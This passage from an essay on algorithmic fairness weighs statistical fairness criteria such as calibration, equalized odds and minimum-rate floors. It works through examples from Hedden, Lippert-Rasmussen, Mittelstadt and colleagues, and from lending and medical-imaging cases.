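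Their principle doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as disproportionate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different problem by comparing two policing algorithms that both track crime patterns and distribute harm unevenly across groups. The two seem morally different, and the paper argues that neither predictive justice nor the statistical criteria can fully explain why.

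### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that most gaps between groups are unfair. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case in which people are randomly given coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts how each person's coin will land. It uses the labelled chance as the risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

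| Room | Risk score | People | Coins that land heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Heads |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | Tails |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Heads |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Tails |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the true positive rate is 90% in room A and 60% in room B, the false positive rates are 30% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. These gaps arise because most coins in room A are strongly weighted toward heads or tails, while all those in room B are close to even. The algorithm satisfies only one of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, calibration within groups.

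Hedden argues from this that the other ten criteria are not requirements of fairness. The algorithm is perfectly fair to people in both rooms, since it ignores which room they are in and no other method could predict better. Yet it violates the ten criteria, and a perfectly fair algorithm cannot violate a requirement of fairness.

The logic is valid, and one counterexample is enough. In this example, a standard correction that satisfies equalized odds with the least loss of accuracy would add randomness to the predictions for room A until its error rates matched room B's. Wrong predictions in room A would rise from four to eight out of 20, and nobody in room B would benefit.

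Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence that something is wrong, and that a fair prediction can feed into an unjust decision or reflect an unjust society. He suggests addressing those injustices where possible, through measures such as reparations, tax changes and different risk thresholds for different groups. The lender could therefore accept his argument and still lower group B's threshold, but it would have to justify the change by its effects on people's lives, not by claiming that unequal true positive rates proved the score unfair.

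### Are people like coins?

Lazar and Stone reply that the example leaves out everything that makes real gaps troubling. It has no background injustice and nothing at stake, and an innocent statistical fact explains the whole difference between the rooms. They think the game would start to look unfair if it were repeated with benefits and burdens attached, and more so if the players lived in an unjust society. Hedden considered adding payoffs and judged that the game would still involve no unfairness based on room membership. This disagreement rests on moral intuition, and more examples of this kind are unlikely to settle it.

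In *People Are Not Coins*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argue that some may be necessary for the systems most used today because of how those systems make predictions. In Hedden's example, the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a credit model predicts what an applicant will do from how other people with similar records behaved, so resembling those people puts some applicants at a disadvantage. This reply limits how far Hedden's example applies, but does not show which criterion a lender should meet.

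Calibration is also easier to maintain in the coin example than with real people. Because each coin's label is its true probability, the scores stay calibrated in expectation however anyone divides the people into groups. A real score, like the lender's before multicalibration, can be calibrated for a whole group but not for its subgroups.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen denies that fairness requires calibration. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a type of job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee judges men and women in the same way, and is right about 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

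| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are equal, but a favourable verdict is much stronger evidence about a man than about a woman. An audit with matched applications would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that there is none. If the committee gave men extra points to bring the two shares closer, few people would think it had removed an unfairness to men. He sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently. In principle, then, courts could adjust risk scores to equalize false positive rates even if the scores lost their calibration.

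The example does not quite refute Hedden. The committee gives verdicts and no risk scores, so precision is what differs between men and women, and Hedden also denies that fairness requires equal precision. The example does conflict with Hedden's view if someone turns the verdicts into probabilities. If the only evidence is the verdict and the applicant's sex, a calibrated score would be 0.84 for a man judged qualified and 0.27 for a woman with the same verdict, which would mark her down because of her sex. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration when it conflicts with ignoring group membership, but many people would find this result plainly unfair.

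In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) partly resolve the conflict between calibration and equalized odds by defining a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and a score can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds even when base rates differ. If fairness requires only Spanning, correcting the error rates need not violate it.

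### Equality that helps nobody

Even someone who thinks a gap is unfair may object to how a correction closes it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell make this objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, using the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it detects 70% of cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system detects 80% of their cancers, and decides that going further would cause too many false alarms. It could still close the remaining gap by missing an extra ten of every 100 cancers in white patients. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers in Black patients, but missing more cancers in white patients would help nobody.

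Standard methods tend to equalise recall by raising it in one group and lowering it in the other. They do this because they maximise accuracy subject to equality, and both groups contain borderline cases that can be reversed with little loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell saw this pattern when they ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits. They also point out that developers usually report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost.

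A worse outcome is also possible, in which every group loses. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise fractures, collapsed lungs and the absence of any disease. Three of their methods added a penalty for differences between groups to the training objective. When the penalty was large enough, the gaps in error rates between ethnic groups disappeared. But no group did better overall, because any rise in recall came with a fall in the true negative rate. The networks also became much worse at ranking patients and estimating their risk.

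These were in-processing methods, and Zhang and colleagues left post-processing to future work, so their results don't show that group thresholds would do the same damage. A threshold leaves the score intact, so a hospital could undo the correction at any time. Some of the original gap may have come from incorrect labels. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that an automatic labeller had marked as showing no disease, and agreed with only 64% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, the group for whom the networks also performed worst.

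A study that measures only gaps between groups can miss such losses. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies across 15 findings on chest X-rays. The strategies differed significantly in performance for the worst-served group, but not in the spread of performance between groups. One of the methods that alter images to disguise patients' characteristics performed worst for the worst-served group.

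### What an egalitarian can reply

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves the situation in one respect even if nobody benefits. Their critics answer that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. The hospital does not need to settle this dispute, because most egalitarians also value welfare. They can agree that the remaining gap is regrettable and still think ten missed cancers are much worse. The objection therefore applies to methods that measure fairness by equality alone, and people who care about equality can accept it.

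Egalitarians have a stronger reply when resources are scarce. If a nursing programme has 100 places, more places for one group mean fewer for another, so one group's loss benefits the other and this is not levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept that reasoning for jobs, education and sports funding, but consider recall in cancer screening different, because finding one patient's cancer does not stop a doctor from finding another's. That is true of the prediction, but less true of the scans that follow it. If a hospital can scan only 500 people a month, a stricter threshold for white patients could free scans for Black patients whose cancers it would otherwise miss.

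Levelling down can also put pressure on an institution to change. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971 to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. In their account, Jackson's decision preserved a racial hierarchy, while gay and lesbian residents understood the county's as temporary support for their cause. Quietly lowering a screening system's recall for white patients would put no pressure on anyone. A hospital could make a case like Benton County's if it publicly suspended the system until its vendor improved it for Black patients, although patients of every group might suffer in the meantime.

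The contrast suggests that equality is partly about how people relate to one another, which error rates don't measure. Marilyn Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) builds on this idea, called relational equality. She argues that most statistical criteria equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

### A floor instead of a gap

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates as an alternative to equality. The developer sets a minimum level of performance for every group, such as 75% recall, and chooses the most accurate model that meets it. This requirement gives the developer no reason to worsen results for a group already above the minimum.

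The earlier example with strict and lenient rules, in which the lender starts with the lenient rule for everyone, shows the difference.

| Requirement | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 550 |
| Equalized odds | 70% | 70% | 600 |
| At least 75% in each group | 80% | 75% | 583 |

To reach the floor, the lender approves a random sixth of the people in group B whom it now refuses. This gives loans to 25 more good payers and 58 more defaulters, and changes no decisions in group A. With a finer score, the lender could instead lower group B's threshold a little and would probably approve fewer defaulters.

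Rystrøm and colleagues consider minimum recall more relevant to medicine than equal opportunity, because a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues favour a related standard, minimax fairness, which means making the error of the worst-served group as small as possible. In their tests, however, no method designed to do this did better than training on equal numbers from each group. The best way to help the worst-served group may therefore be to change how the model is trained rather than to correct its outputs afterwards.

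A floor has weaknesses too. It permits a recall of 99% in one group and 75% in another, which may be hard to defend to the second group if the system is a public service. Someone must choose its height, and no calculation can determine how many false alarms a detected cancer is worth. The 58 extra defaulters in group B may also be worse off for having borrowed.

### Losing by a random draw

In the same example, the lender satisfied equalized odds by ignoring some of group A's scores at random. People in group A who pass the lenient rule then have an 86% chance of a loan, and those who fail it have a 6% chance. On average, the lender turns down 77 of the 550 people who pass, including 56 who would have repaid, and approves 27 of the 450 who fail.

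A defender can say that the draw singles nobody out, because everyone in group A who passes the rule faces the same risk, while a fixed rule would always refuse the same kind of person. Ordinary lending also involves luck, since equally accurate models often disagree about an applicant and the lender happens to use one of them. But that luck reflects the limits of what the lender can find out, whereas the random correction discards information the lender already has.

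People generally accept lotteries when something is scarce and everyone in the draw has an equal claim to it. Neither condition holds here. The loans refused in group A do not go to anyone in group B, and according to the lender's own evidence, the people who pass have stronger claims than those who fail. Hedden observes that treating someone worse for no reason can be unfair to that person even when the treatment is unrelated to their group. This correction does depend on group, because people in group B who pass the same rule face no draw.

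Other random decisions are easier to defend. If the original lender wanted a true positive rate of 40% in group B, it could approve a random half of the 240 people who scored 0.4. Because they all have the same score, a draw would respect their equal claims if the lender had no better way to tell them apart. But it could use job history, since those who had held a job for five years were three times as likely to repay as the others. The draw that lifts group B to the 75% floor is also less objectionable than the one in group A. It gives some people a chance they would not otherwise have and takes no loan from anyone, though people in group A with equally weak files get no such chance.

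A lender that randomizes must also decide whether refused applicants may reapply. If every refused applicant in group A reapplied once and got a new draw, the group's true positive rate would rise to 81% and its false positive rate to 38%, and the lender would no longer meet equalized odds. To keep the rates equal, the lender would have to hold applicants to their first draw. Someone who passed the rule but lost the draw would then stay refused, whatever they added to their file.
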